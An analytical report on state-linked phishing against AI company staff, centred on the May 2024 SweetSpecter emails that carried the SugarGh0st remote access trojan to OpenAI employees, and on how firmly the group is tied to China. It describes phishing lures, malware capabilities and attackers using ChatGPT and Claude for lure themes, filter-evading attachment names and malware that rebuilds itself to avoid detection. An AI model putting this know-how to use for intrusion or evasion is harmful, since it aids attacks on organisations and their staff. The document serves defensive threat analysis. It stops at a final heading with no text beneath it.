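# State-linked phishing and intrusion attempts against AI company staff: what published threat reports show

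## What counts as a state-linked attempt on AI company staff, and who reports one?

Since 2024, a handful of published reports have described hackers with suspected government ties trying to get into the accounts or computers of employees of AI companies. These attempts typically begin with phishing messages, which try to trick the recipient into running malicious software (malware) or giving up a login. In the best documented case, from May 2024, a suspected China-based group emailed malware to employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

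An attempt is state-linked when the organisation reporting it judges that the attackers work for a government or in line with a government's interests. These judgements vary widely in strength, and the link can be indirect. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that a state can use a criminal group to act on its behalf, which makes the state's involvement easier to deny. The link can also run through a company. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an influence operation whose operators likely worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. That case involved social media posts, but a contractor could also send phishing emails for a government client.

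An attempt counts even if it fails, for example because a filter stops the message before anyone reads it. Messages sent to an employee's private mailbox also count. A break-in through a flaw in a company's server is a different route, even if the same people are behind it, because nobody at the company receives anything.

### Why an employee's account is worth attacking

An ordinary work account gives access to internal messages, code and research plans. An attacker who takes it over can pose as its owner and use the owner's legitimate access to reach other systems, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Common cyber attacks* (2016).

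Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the obvious target because whoever copies them can run the model. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and a researcher's mailbox is unlikely to contain them, but access to the mailbox can help an attacker reach them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. One is social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than machines. RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remain.

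Know-how is easier to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, points out that a training recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads, and that some valuable techniques fit into a few sentences. A thief may need access to only one mailbox to get those. According to the report, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements together halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe, but one without them could sell it.

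Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, who rated social engineering as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker in RAND's scheme, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. Their report adapts the method of RAND's 2024 scoring, which assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available defences. The rating therefore isn't evidence that an amateur could talk their way into a leading AI developer, though it suggests that a low-cost email is worth trying.

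### How an attempt works, and the words for it

Bulk phishing goes to anyone with an email address. In spear phishing, the sender chooses specific people, often after finding out who works on what, and tailors a pretext to them.

The message may carry an attachment that installs a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that lets an outsider control the infected computer and copy its files. The infected computer then connects to a command-and-control server, which the attackers use to send orders and receive stolen data, according to *Targeted Threat Index*, a study by Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues of malicious emails to human rights groups and other civil society organisations. Attackers can use an off-the-shelf RAT such as the NCSC's example, Poison Ivy, which was readily available to anyone and had been in wide use for years.

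Other messages try to steal the victim's login. Adversary-in-the-middle phishing does this without malware on the victim's computer. The victim lands on a fake login page that relays the password and one-time code to the real service and captures the resulting session. An alert from the University of California, San Francisco describes a fake Microsoft 365 page with the organisation's branding that collected the password, the second-factor code and the session cookie (the token that keeps a browser logged in).

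Analysts group such incidents before they know who is behind them. An activity cluster is a set of incidents that share tools, infrastructure or targets. Proofpoint, an email security company, puts the prefix "UNK_" on clusters that it has not yet observed enough to give a permanent number. *Artificial Sweetener*, its brief on the May 2024 emails, uses this prefix. Attribution is the further judgement of who carried out an operation, with the evidence for it and the stated confidence. It requires more evidence than clustering does. For example, two emails that lead to the same server may well come from the same operators, and analysts can establish that without knowing who the operators work for.

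### Who publishes, and what each can see

Three kinds of body publish first-hand reports: AI developers, security companies and governments.

Several AI developers have threat-intelligence teams, which track hostile groups. These teams can see what people type into the company's models and from which accounts. The company can also examine its own mail and computers, so it is best placed to know about an attempt on its staff, provided a person or an automated system notices it.

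A company that filters email sees messages on their way to its customers, including the sender, the recipients and the attachment. Proofpoint's *Fraud Trends* puts the volume at more than 2 billion potentially malicious emails a month. But this telemetry, the data a security company collects from its customers' systems, covers only those customers, and a mail filter will not catch an approach by phone. Firms that investigate breaches usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and they see a few networks in detail. Security companies sell some of what they learn. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how analysts describe hacking groups, mentions subscriptions that cost six figures.

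OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) reports a set of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that two security companies already tracked, Proofpoint as UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity as UTA0388. In at least one instance, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The companies' views complement each other because OpenAI could see the account and its use of the model, while the security companies had been following the phishing.

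Governments can draw on police and intelligence sources that no company has, but they share much of what they know directly with the victims. In the year covered by its 2024 Annual Review, the NCSC handled 430 incidents, 347 of which involved some extraction of data, and sent 542 notifications to organisations about incidents affecting them. An outsider cannot tell from those totals whether any of the organisations was an AI developer.

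### Misuse disclosures and own-staff disclosures

Most threat intelligence that AI developers publish is not about attacks on the developers themselves. A misuse disclosure is a developer's report that someone used its models for harm, usually against third parties, while an own-staff disclosure is a report of an attempt on the developer's employees or their accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains a typical misuse disclosure. It reports that a Russian espionage operator used the company's Claude models in phishing and intrusions against Ukrainian and other European government bodies. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) discloses an attempt on the company's own staff, reporting that a group of that name emailed them malware.

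A single document can report both an attack on company staff and misuse of the company's models. OpenAI's case study describes the emails to its staff, then discloses misuse by a cluster of ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure, whose users asked about software vulnerabilities and wanted help with scripts. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing the report that contains the case study, counts more than 20 operations that had tried to use the company's models but does not mention the emails. Counting threat reports will therefore overstate the number of attacks on AI companies, and readers who rely only on the announcements may miss attacks that did occur.

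The two kinds of disclosure also support different conclusions. If Russian operators use Claude to phish Ukrainian officials, that is evidence of the operators' abilities and their interest in using an American model, but not of an attempt to break into Anthropic. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify because the developer is itself the victim. Anthropic counts it as misuse of its models, which seems right for this report because a distiller can use the ordinary service without deceiving any employee.

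### Was the target chosen, and how much did the attempt cost?

Whether an attempt is opportunistic and whether it is well-resourced are separate questions, though people often combine them by asking whether these attempts are sustained and well-resourced or merely opportunistic. An opportunistic attacker targets whoever is vulnerable or responds. "Well-resourced" describes the resources the attacker used, such as unknown software flaws, custom tools, long preparation or several teams.

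RAND's scale of attackers has the same problem. Its 2024 report runs from "opportunistic (often financially driven) criminals" to "highly resourced nation-state operations", and the detailed version defines each level by people, time and money. The second-lowest level, "professional opportunistic efforts", means about one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. The highest means about 1,000 people with years and $1 billion. RAND acknowledges combining several factors into one scale, which is reasonable for a defender deciding how much protection to build. The scale is less useful for interpreting an incident, because an attacker with a small budget can still choose a victim deliberately.

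Other work treats these questions separately. The NCSC asks whether an attack is targeted and, separately, whether its tools are off-the-shelf or bespoke, and notes that attackers generally try off-the-shelf tools first. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* distinguishes targeted incidents by their tasking, the assignment behind them, rather than by their malware. Hardy and colleagues collected 817 suspicious emails from 10 civil society organisations and scored the targeted ones on the sophistication of both the malware and the deception. The malware was fairly crude, and the senders had put much more effort into the wording. These scores do not match the two questions exactly, because careful wording also takes time and effort, but the finding shows that attackers readily use crude tools against victims they have chosen.

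Four invented examples cover the combinations.

| | Low expenditure | High expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| **Target not chosen** | A gang sends the same fake parcel notice to 400,000 addresses. One belongs to a recruiter at an AI company. | A group buys an unknown flaw in a popular remote-access product and breaks into every company that runs it. An AI company happens to be among them. |
| **Target chosen** | One person looks up eight researchers at an AI company and sends them a bogus conference invitation with an off-the-shelf RAT attached. | A team spends five months posing as a research partner to one engineer, then sends a link that exploits an unknown browser flaw. |

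The usual phrase doesn't cover the conference invitation, because someone chose those eight people but put very little effort into targeting them. None of the four examples shows who was responsible, because an intelligence service can send bulk mail and a criminal gang can work on a single company for months.

It has also become harder to judge how much an operation spent. Anthropic's 2026 report claims that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI models now supply skills and tools that once required a team. The Russian operator it describes had AI agents that automatically rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic is generalising from cases it selected as notable, so the claim may not hold generally. Still, a custom tool is probably weaker evidence of a large budget in 2026 than it was in 2024.

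An operation is sustained if it returns to the same organisation over months and changes method after failure. A single wave, meaning one batch of messages from the same actor with the same lure in a short period, cannot show that an operation is sustained, even if the sender chose the recipients well.

Press coverage of the May 2024 emails paid little attention to these distinctions. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that fewer than 10 people had received the message, and called AI operators "prime targets" for hackers seeking trade secrets. When OpenAI gave its own account that October, Fiegerman's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) described renewed concern that "bad actors in Beijing" want to steal from top American AI companies. The reported motive may well be correct. It is harder to tell whether the public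 record supports claims of sustained, well-resourced campaigns against AI company staff, only routine opportunistic activity, or something in between, and how much anyone can infer from so few reports.

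## What did SweetSpecter send to OpenAI's employees in May 2024?

SweetSpecter emailed a small group of people, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Opening the attached file on a Windows computer would have installed a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st. OpenAI says the attempt failed.

There are two first-hand accounts. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* (2024), the *Artificial Sweetener* post of 16 May, describes the email, the malware and the server behind it, but does not name the company the recipients were connected to. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, names the company and explains what happened to the messages. Both give the same file name for the attachment, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its image of the email, so the two companies are almost certainly describing the same messages.

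### The email and its attachment

Proofpoint reported that the email came from a free account, so the senders didn't need to break into a real organisation's mail system or set up a convincing address. According to Axios, the sender claimed to rely on the AI tool for work and said the attached file contained more details. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) adds that the sender asked the recipient either to answer questions about the problem or to forward them to the relevant technical staff.

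The request to forward the questions could have helped the attackers reach engineers whose addresses they might not have had. The obvious next step for a recipient who couldn't answer was to send the attachment to an engineer, who would then have received it from a colleague. Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI reports that anyone forwarded it.

The attachment, "some problems.zip", was a compressed folder containing a Windows shortcut. A shortcut normally opens a program or a document, but it can also run commands. This one would have started a script that opened a Word document listing what looked like ChatGPT error and service messages, roughly what the recipient would have expected. While the recipient read it, the script would have decrypted SugarGh0st and run it in the background.

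Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI mentions a software flaw. The attack depended on someone opening the folder and then the shortcut on a Windows computer, since the shortcut would not have worked on a Mac or a phone. Neither company says what kind of computers the recipients had.

Little of this was new. In November 2023, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, had published a detailed analysis of SugarGh0st that described two ways attackers delivered it, and the May 2024 emails reused one of them. Proofpoint found that the shortcut was nearly identical to those Cisco Talos had made public, with many of the same faked timestamps. The script also relied on a legitimate third-party tool. Proofpoint had a record of that file from February 2022 and knew it had been used in unrelated attacks. The main changes were a different control server, a slightly altered setting for keeping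 the malware running, and a shorter list of commands the malware could carry out.

Defenders had therefore been able to study the attackers' method for about six months. This may help explain why OpenAI's filters stopped the messages, although OpenAI does not say how the filters detected them.

### What the malware could do

SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, a trojan whose source code has been public since 2008. The copy that Cisco Talos analysed in 2023 gave its operators almost full control of a computer. It recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and could use the camera. It could also search, copy, move and delete files, send them to the control server, and run commands from that server. Because it could download other programs, the operators could have added functions that SugarGh0st lacked.

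At an AI developer, a keystroke log would record passwords, and screenshots would capture internal documents even if employees couldn't download them. An attacker with this access could wait for an employee to open something interesting.

One of SugarGh0st's custom features looks for traces of ODBC, a standard way for Windows programs to connect to databases. Dark Reading suggested that this probably helped attackers steal data and move to other systems. That may be right, but the feature was already in a sample compiled in August 2023, when the operators were apparently targeting Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and people in South Korea. The feature is therefore not evidence of an interest in AI companies.

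Proofpoint found that the May 2024 version accepted fewer commands than the one analyzed in 2023, but did not list those that had been removed. It found the same keystroke logging and methods for copying data out in both versions. OpenAI's description also mentions screenshots and arbitrary commands, so the most useful functions had probably survived.

### Who received it

Proofpoint counted fewer than 10 apparent targets. After searching public sources, its researchers concluded that all of them seemed to have a direct connection to "a single leading US-based artificial intelligence organization". Almost all the recipient addresses in this and the group's earlier campaigns also appeared to be public, so whoever chose these people didn't need inside help to find them.

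People with a direct connection to a company do not necessarily work there. In its opening paragraph, Proofpoint describes the campaign as aimed at American organisations working on AI, in academia, private industry and government. That is hard to reconcile with a list of fewer than 10 people tied to one organisation. Perhaps some of them also held university or government posts, or perhaps Proofpoint had seen other messages that it did not describe. The first explanation seems more likely because Proofpoint gives its count for the whole May campaign.

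Neither first-hand account identifies an AI company other than OpenAI that SweetSpecter emailed, and later summaries do not settle whether there were others. Cisco Talos wrote of a single organisation "across academia, the private technology sector, and government services", though it is hard to see how one organisation could span all three. Two years afterwards, ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* described the targets as people in academia, government and high-profile private AI firms, including employees of OpenAI. That wording could easily suggest that SweetSpecter had emailed several AI companies.

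OpenAI says only that "a small number" of its employees were targeted. If some of the recipients Proofpoint counted worked elsewhere, the number of OpenAI employees targeted could be lower than the usual "fewer than 10" implies.

Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns, including the May emails, since SugarGh0st became public in November 2023. The earlier targets included an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a government body in South Asia. There may have been others outside its customers' mail. OpenAI instead describes the group's previous targets as political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. It says it knew of no earlier public report of the group targeting an American AI company.

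Cisco Talos, which was also tracking SugarGh0st, found decoy documents that pointed mostly to government bodies, including the foreign ministries of Angola, Kazakhstan, India and Latvia. It had low confidence in this list because it inferred the targets from the documents rather than from known recipients. Even so, an AI company looks like an unusual target for the malware's users.

### The tip and the ChatGPT accounts

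In May 2024, an outside source that OpenAI calls credible told the company that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing malicious attachments to the corporate and personal accounts of some OpenAI employees.

OpenAI does not name this source. The tip may have come from Proofpoint, which supplied the image of the email, from Yahoo, or from someone else. Proofpoint thanks Yahoo's security team for collaborating on the investigation, and Yahoo runs a large personal email service, so it may have been able to see messages to private mailboxes.

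OpenAI also does not claim to have recognised the campaign before the outside tip. Its filters blocked the messages to corporate addresses, but that can happen without anyone at the company realising that an email is part of a targeted attempt. Without the tip, OpenAI might never have known there was a campaign to disclose.

After the tip, OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed were targets. Its investigators also looked into the wider infrastructure behind the emails, which led them to the linked ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI banned the accounts. It judged that they likely belonged to SweetSpecter, based on a credible source's assessment.

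OpenAI lists 12 examples of what the account holders asked for:

- Five were general questions, for instance about weaknesses in various applications, about the content management systems popular abroad, and about how people build internet-wide scanners.
- Two were closer to an attack. In one, the user wanted help finding ways to exploit systems belonging to a prominent car manufacturer.
- Three concerned code, and two of these involved sending text messages automatically.
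- Two concerned lures. One user wanted themes that would interest government employees, along with attachment names that filters would not block. Another wanted variations on a job recruitment message.

None of the 12 example requests that OpenAI gives mentions OpenAI or any other AI company. The requests about lures involved government employees and job offers. The web version of OpenAI's case study says the accounts used AI to "support spear-phishing activity", which readers may take to mean that ChatGPT helped write the email to OpenAI's staff. The group may have used ChatGPT for the May email, since the 12 requests are only examples and have no dates, but OpenAI doesn't say that it did.

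OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to give the operators any new capability, or anything they couldn't have found in public sources. Outsiders can't fully check this because OpenAI described the requests but didn't publish the replies. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its product did little harm. Still, the examples support its conclusion. One question was about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that security researchers had been writing about since 2021. The other general questions also sound like things a competent attacker could look up.

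OpenAI's finding does not rule out that a tool could save an attacker time without offering anything new. It also applies only to the models of the time, so later models would need their own assessment. OpenAI says in the same report that it had not seen GPT-4o, then one of its main models, materially advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities.

### The messages to personal mailboxes

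OpenAI's statements about the outcome do not quite match. In the executive summary of its October report, OpenAI says SweetSpecter was "unsuccessfully" phishing personal and corporate addresses. At the end of the case study, it says its security mechanisms blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes". But the passage explaining how OpenAI knows this covers only corporate accounts. After contacting employees, the security team found that existing controls had kept the messages from reaching "their corporate emails".

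A company normally can't filter mail sent to personal accounts with other providers, so OpenAI's explanation accounts for only some of the messages. Fiegerman quoted the narrower sentence and reported that the attempt failed, without mentioning the personal accounts.

The mail provider may have caught the messages sent to personal accounts, or the recipients may have ignored them. The employees may also have told OpenAI's security team that they had opened nothing. In that case, "unsuccessfully" is accurate and OpenAI did not give its reason for saying so.

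However, asking people is not a very reliable check. The decoy document would have made the attachment look harmless, so a recipient who opened it might not have thought it worth mentioning. The version of SugarGh0st that Cisco Talos analysed could also erase Windows event logs, which investigators check for signs of an intrusion. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone examined employees' own computers.

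The only outside evidence on whether anyone opened the attachment is weak. An infected computer would have had to look up the internet address of the control server. Cisco Talos could see such lookups by users of Cisco's Umbrella service, and reported them only up to 21 April, before the May campaign. This is consistent with nobody having opened the attachment, but also with somebody having opened it on a home computer, since most home computers probably don't use Umbrella.

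The attempt still most likely failed, since neither company reports an infection and OpenAI followed up with its staff. But while there is good published evidence that it failed against corporate accounts, there is little for personal ones. An infected home computer could also have mattered, for instance if an employee used it to log in to work.

### What the senders wanted

Proofpoint judged it likely that the attackers wanted non-public information about generative AI. This is an inference, because no one saw them steal anything. Proofpoint cited the subject of the email, the choice of AI experts as recipients, the interest in reaching "technical personnel" and in a particular piece of software, and the campaign's narrow scope. It said it could not attribute the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

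The choice of recipients is the best evidence, because the senders picked a few people connected to one leading AI developer when they could have written to thousands of companies. The subject of the email shows little by itself, since anyone trying to fool people connected with OpenAI would be wise to write about ChatGPT. The same goes for the interest in a particular piece of software. The request for technical staff is more suggestive, but a real customer with a broken product might also ask for them.

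The group may also have wanted information about OpenAI's users. OpenAI holds their conversations with ChatGPT, and some of them would interest an intelligence service. The group's earlier targets included a telecommunications company and a media organisation, which also hold information about other people. Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI raises this possibility, and the theft of technical secrets seems the more natural explanation for emails to AI experts. Knowing whether the recipients trained models or had access to user accounts would help to settle the question, but neither company has published their jobs.

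### The Reuters story of 8 May

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a news report about American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. It said such limits could lead China-aligned hackers to target people with access to the technology.

The report is Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (8 May 2024). Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering restricting exports of the most advanced proprietary AI models, but was far from finalising a proposal. At the time, American companies could sell such models to almost anyone without government oversight.

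Proofpoint first observed the malicious attachment on the same day.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Someone registers the domain later used for the control server | Cisco Talos |
| 21 April | Cisco's records still show lookups of that domain | Cisco Talos |
| 8 May | The news story on possible export limits appears | Reuters |
| 8 May | Proofpoint first observes the attachment and the decoy document | Proofpoint |
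| 16 May | Proofpoint publishes its account | Proofpoint |

For the story to have prompted the emails, the attackers would have had to read it, choose a target, find the addresses, and prepare the message and the decoy within hours. This is just possible, because they already had the malware and a tested way of delivering it, and may have had to write only the text of the email and the fake error messages. But the attachment may well have been older than 8 May, since a "first observed" date records when a security company saw something, which can be some time after it was created. Proofpoint also gives 8 May for the control server's domain, although Cisco Talos found that the domain dated from March.

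The domain shows that the attackers did part of their preparation before the story, but not when they chose OpenAI as a target, since they could have set up the server for other targets and reused it.

Proofpoint called the theft of AI information the "likely" objective, but a reaction to American restrictions only "possible". Dark Reading blurred this distinction when it wrote that Proofpoint saw the campaign as a likely attempt to take AI secrets "following recent reports" of the restrictions, which makes those reports sound like part of the explanation.

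A broader version of the argument doesn't depend on the story. As Reuters noted, the United States had spent the previous two years blocking exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials had been discussing limits on AI models since at least December 2023. A Chinese intelligence service that wanted American AI research had plenty of reason to look for it before 8 May. That reason applied just as much in January or the previous autumn, so it doesn't help explain why the emails arrived in May.

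## How firmly is SweetSpecter tied to the Chinese state?

There is fairly good published evidence that SweetSpecter's operators speak Chinese. The evidence that they work in China is thinner, and nobody seems to have published anything connecting them to a particular Chinese agency or contractor. They probably work for the state in some way, but that is an inference, based mainly on the fact that the same operators appear to have spent much of their effort on foreign ministries.

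To call the emails to OpenAI's staff a Chinese state operation, one has to accept five claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The May 2024 emails carried SugarGh0st | Proofpoint, OpenAI | Stated as fact |
| The senders also ran earlier SugarGh0st campaigns | Proofpoint; Cisco Talos by implication | No level given |
| They speak Chinese | Cisco Talos | Low in November 2023, medium in June 2024 |
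| They are based in China | OpenAI | "Suspected" |
| They work for the Chinese state | None of the three | None |

### The malware and the servers

SugarGh0st alone does little to identify the senders. Cisco Talos traces its parent, Gh0st RAT, to a Chinese group called the C. Rufus Security Team, but anyone can adapt the published code. Proofpoint calls Gh0st RAT a commodity trojan that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use, which makes such attackers more likely but doesn't rule out others. Unit 42's *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, a May 2024 study by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly warns that Gh0st RAT and other tools popular with Chinese groups don't establish attribution on their own, because other attackers can get them too.

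SugarGh0st is a better clue to the attackers' identity than Gh0st RAT, since neither Cisco Talos nor Proofpoint reports that the customised code is public, but groups can share private tools. Cisco Talos wrote that Proofpoint's findings showed "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st, which could mean that more groups were using it or that one group was attacking new kinds of target. The near-identical shortcut files don't prove that one group was responsible, because an imitator could have copied the published originals.

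The servers are harder to imitate. Proofpoint found that the control domain from the May emails had briefly shared an IP address with an older domain, made to look like Google Drive, that SugarGh0st's operators had used in 2023. All the servers Proofpoint identified for the group also appeared to be on one hosting network. Unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address, so the overlap alone would not prove much, but coincidence is much less likely when both domains control the same uncommon malware.

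Cisco Talos also saw computers looking up the older domain until mid-May 2024, so the earlier operation was apparently still running when the emails went to OpenAI's staff. In June, Cisco Talos gave the name SneakyChef to the group it blamed for the earlier attacks, and discussed the domain from the May emails among that group's control servers. SneakyChef and SweetSpecter are probably two companies' names for the same operators, although neither company has said so outright.

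This kind of grouping may become less reliable. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware, and expects this to make it much harder to group attacks by the behaviour behind them. If a group can easily write new malware for each campaign, analysts will less often find the same trojan in different attacks.

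### Do the operators speak Chinese?

Cisco Talos concluded with low confidence that the operators spoke Chinese. Word documents record the name of the last person to edit them, and in two of the decoy documents from 2023, that name was in simplified Chinese characters. One translates roughly as "sing lightly, croon", and the other seemed to be the name of a Chinese novelist. Cisco Talos also cited the choice of a Gh0st RAT variant and Chinese hackers' history of targeting Uzbekistan.

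An attacker can fake a name like this, and someone did fake the timestamps in the shortcut files. But a deliberate false trail seems unlikely, because anyone trying to frame Chinese hackers would probably leave something more conspicuous than two nicknames in the properties of decoy documents.

By June 2024 Cisco Talos had raised its confidence to medium. It had found further language traces in a new kind of attachment, a self-extracting archive. It had also found a second trojan, SpiceRAT, which the group sent from the same email address as SugarGh0st. That address had sent at least 28 different malicious attachments. The group used a legitimate Samsung program to install SpiceRAT, and Cisco Talos noted that attackers had abused the same program to install two other trojans, PlugX and SPIVY. Unit 42 associates PlugX largely with Chinese groups, though it says others can use it.

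The case is weaker in one respect than "medium confidence" might suggest. Cisco Talos counts the group's targets, including foreign ministries, as evidence that its members speak Chinese, but had only low confidence in its list of targets. Citing the ministries again to show that the members work for Beijing counts the same evidence twice.

Proofpoint found the same kind of language traces in the group's earlier campaigns, and said that it had no other intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It reported no such traces in the May emails. The evidence that the people who emailed OpenAI's staff speak Chinese therefore depends on the same people having run the earlier campaigns. The two companies' findings are also not fully independent, since both thank Yahoo's security team for helping with their investigations.

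### Are they in China?

Chinese speakers live in many countries. Simplified characters make Taiwan and Hong Kong less likely, but people in Singapore and Malaysia use them too. A rented server can be far from the person renting it, so the hosting network is weak evidence of where the operators are.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI places SweetSpecter in China, and it describes this as "suspected". Its case study cites an "assessment from a credible source", but as support for the claim that the banned ChatGPT accounts likely belonged to the group. OpenAI gives no separate reason for placing the group in China, although it links to research by Cisco Talos, Proofpoint and Unit 42.

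OpenAI may well have had better evidence than it published. It could see how the account holders connected to ChatGPT and what they typed. OpenAI says it used ChatGPT to translate some of their conversations, so at least some were presumably not in English, but it doesn't name the language. The unnamed source may also have known more. Protecting a source makes sense, since the attackers read these reports too, but it means outsiders can't tell how much the assessment adds. If the source was Proofpoint, it may add nothing, because Proofpoint had already said publicly that it had only the language traces.

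OpenAI used stronger wording in other cases. The same October 2024 report described CyberAv3ngers as a suspected affiliate of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, citing public reporting, but named no Chinese body in connection with SweetSpecter. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the case study of ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with UNK_DROPPITCH, found "hallmarks consistent with PRC intelligence requirements". Perhaps OpenAI didn't think the evidence was good enough to write something similar about SweetSpecter.

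### Two things called SweetSpecter

A reader who searches for SweetSpecter will soon find a much firmer attribution. Unit 42 has high confidence that the group behind Operation Diplomatic Specter, a spying campaign against at least seven government bodies, acts on behalf of Chinese state-aligned interests. The evidence is far more extensive than anything published about the emails to OpenAI's staff:

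- The group used infrastructure that Unit 42 had otherwise seen only Chinese state hackers use.
- Over several months, its operators mostly worked from nine to five in the time zone that China shares with several other Asian countries.
- Their scripts contained comments in Mandarin.
- They rented some servers from Chinese providers, and some of those services were on sale only in yuan.

But in Unit 42's study, SweetSpecter is the name of a backdoor that this group used. Unit 42 chose the name because the backdoor resembled SugarGh0st. According to Malpedia, a malware catalogue, the study came out on 23 May 2024, one week after Proofpoint named the people behind the emails UNK_SweetSpecter.

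OpenAI seems to have treated SweetSpecter and the group behind Operation Diplomatic Specter as the same. It wrote that SweetSpecter's previous activity had focused on "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia", which is Unit 42's wording for Operation Diplomatic Specter, and linked to Unit 42's study. OpenAI may have confused the two, or its source may have known that the same people were behind both. The second explanation would fit SneakyChef's apparent targets, which include governments in all three regions.

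Similarities in the malware are some evidence of a connection. Unit 42 found that the backdoor and SugarGh0st store data under the same Windows registry entries and label their campaigns by year and month in the same format. This could be because one group uses both programs, or because the programs share a developer or supplier. However, none of the domains or internet addresses Unit 42 published match those in Proofpoint's post, and the Diplomatic Specter group broke in through known flaws in mail servers, whereas SweetSpecter sent phishing emails. Unit 42's high confidence therefore doesn't automatically apply to the emails.

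The stronger attribution has since become firmer. Unit 42 sorts hackers into activity clusters, temporary groups and named actors, and promotes them as evidence accumulates. Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors* (2025) reported that Unit 42 promoted the Diplomatic Specter group to a named actor, Phantom Taurus, on 30 September 2025. Unit 42 lists the SweetSpecter backdoor among Phantom Taurus's tools, but mentions neither OpenAI nor SugarGh0st.

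The Cisco Talos posts of June 2024 seem to be the last substantial public research into who belongs to SweetSpecter, the group that emailed OpenAI's staff, and no government appears to have publicly named its sponsor. Kazakhstan's government disclosed a SugarGh0st campaign in February 2024, but Cisco Talos cites that disclosure only for the technique the attackers used.

### Do they work for the state?

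Proofpoint said it could not "attribute the campaigns with high confidence to a specific state objective". That wording leaves room for a lower-confidence judgement, but Proofpoint clearly declined to call the emails a state operation.

Proofpoint's provisional UNK_ prefix also leaves the question open. It doesn't imply government backing, since Proofpoint gave the name UNK_GreenSec to a set of cybercriminals. Microsoft similarly keeps a temporary name on a group until it has high confidence about the group's origin or identity, and Google uses "UNC", for "uncategorized". OpenAI dropped the prefix from UNK_SweetSpecter, which can easily make the name look more settled than it is.

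The best argument for a state link is the list of victims, because criminals who want money usually choose a wider range of targets and go after people who can pay. SneakyChef seems to have targeted foreign ministries across Asia and Africa, as well as Angola's fisheries ministry, whose documents would be hard to make money from. Most of its decoys were scans of government documents that Cisco Talos could not find online, which suggests that the group had already stolen from governments. OpenAI reports that SweetSpecter was phishing "governments around the world" at the same time as OpenAI employees.

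Some details fit crime better than state espionage. One of the Korean decoys from 2023 was a news story about a cryptocurrency, and another imitated a Microsoft account notice. Speaking Chinese isn't evidence of government work either. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes another Chinese-speaking group, TA4922, that Proofpoint considers likely to be after money. A group can also mix crime with espionage. Proofpoint says TA829, a criminal group, occasionally spies in line with Russian interests.

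Espionage is still the better explanation for SweetSpecter, because the many ministries it targeted are stronger evidence than a couple of ambiguous decoys. If Chinese-speaking spies are collecting foreign ministry documents, the Chinese government is the most obvious customer.

Fiegerman noted that China has repeatedly denied American claims that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks, and has accused outsiders of running smear campaigns, but quoted no Chinese response about SweetSpecter in particular. A government would probably issue the same general denial whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is very weak evidence either way.

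### Contractors

Even if the Chinese state is the customer, the people sending the emails may work for a private company. Leaked data has revealed extensive cooperation between private firms and the state in China's hacking operations, according to *Cyber menu 2025*, an assessment by Estonia's state cybersecurity authority (RIA). Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026), a study of phishing against journalists and civil society, describes a shift to state-sponsored attacks by private contractors. One group in the study probably only breaks into email accounts. Citizen Lab suggests it may have been hired just for that, while others carry out surveillance or harassment.

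SweetSpecter's targets include ministries, a telecommunications company and an AI developer. A contractor with several clients could have targets this varied, but so could an intelligence agency with broad responsibilities.

A contractor could have emailed OpenAI's staff on an agency's orders, or on its own initiative in the hope of selling whatever it stole. The emails, malware and servers would look the same in both cases, but the state's responsibility and the risk to OpenAI would be quite different. An agency that wants OpenAI's research has a reason to try again after a failure, whereas a contractor looking for something to sell might move on to an easier target.

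The group that sent the phishing emails might not be the one that would have used the access. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes hacking groups that pass their access to others, which complicates attribution.

### How the wording hardened

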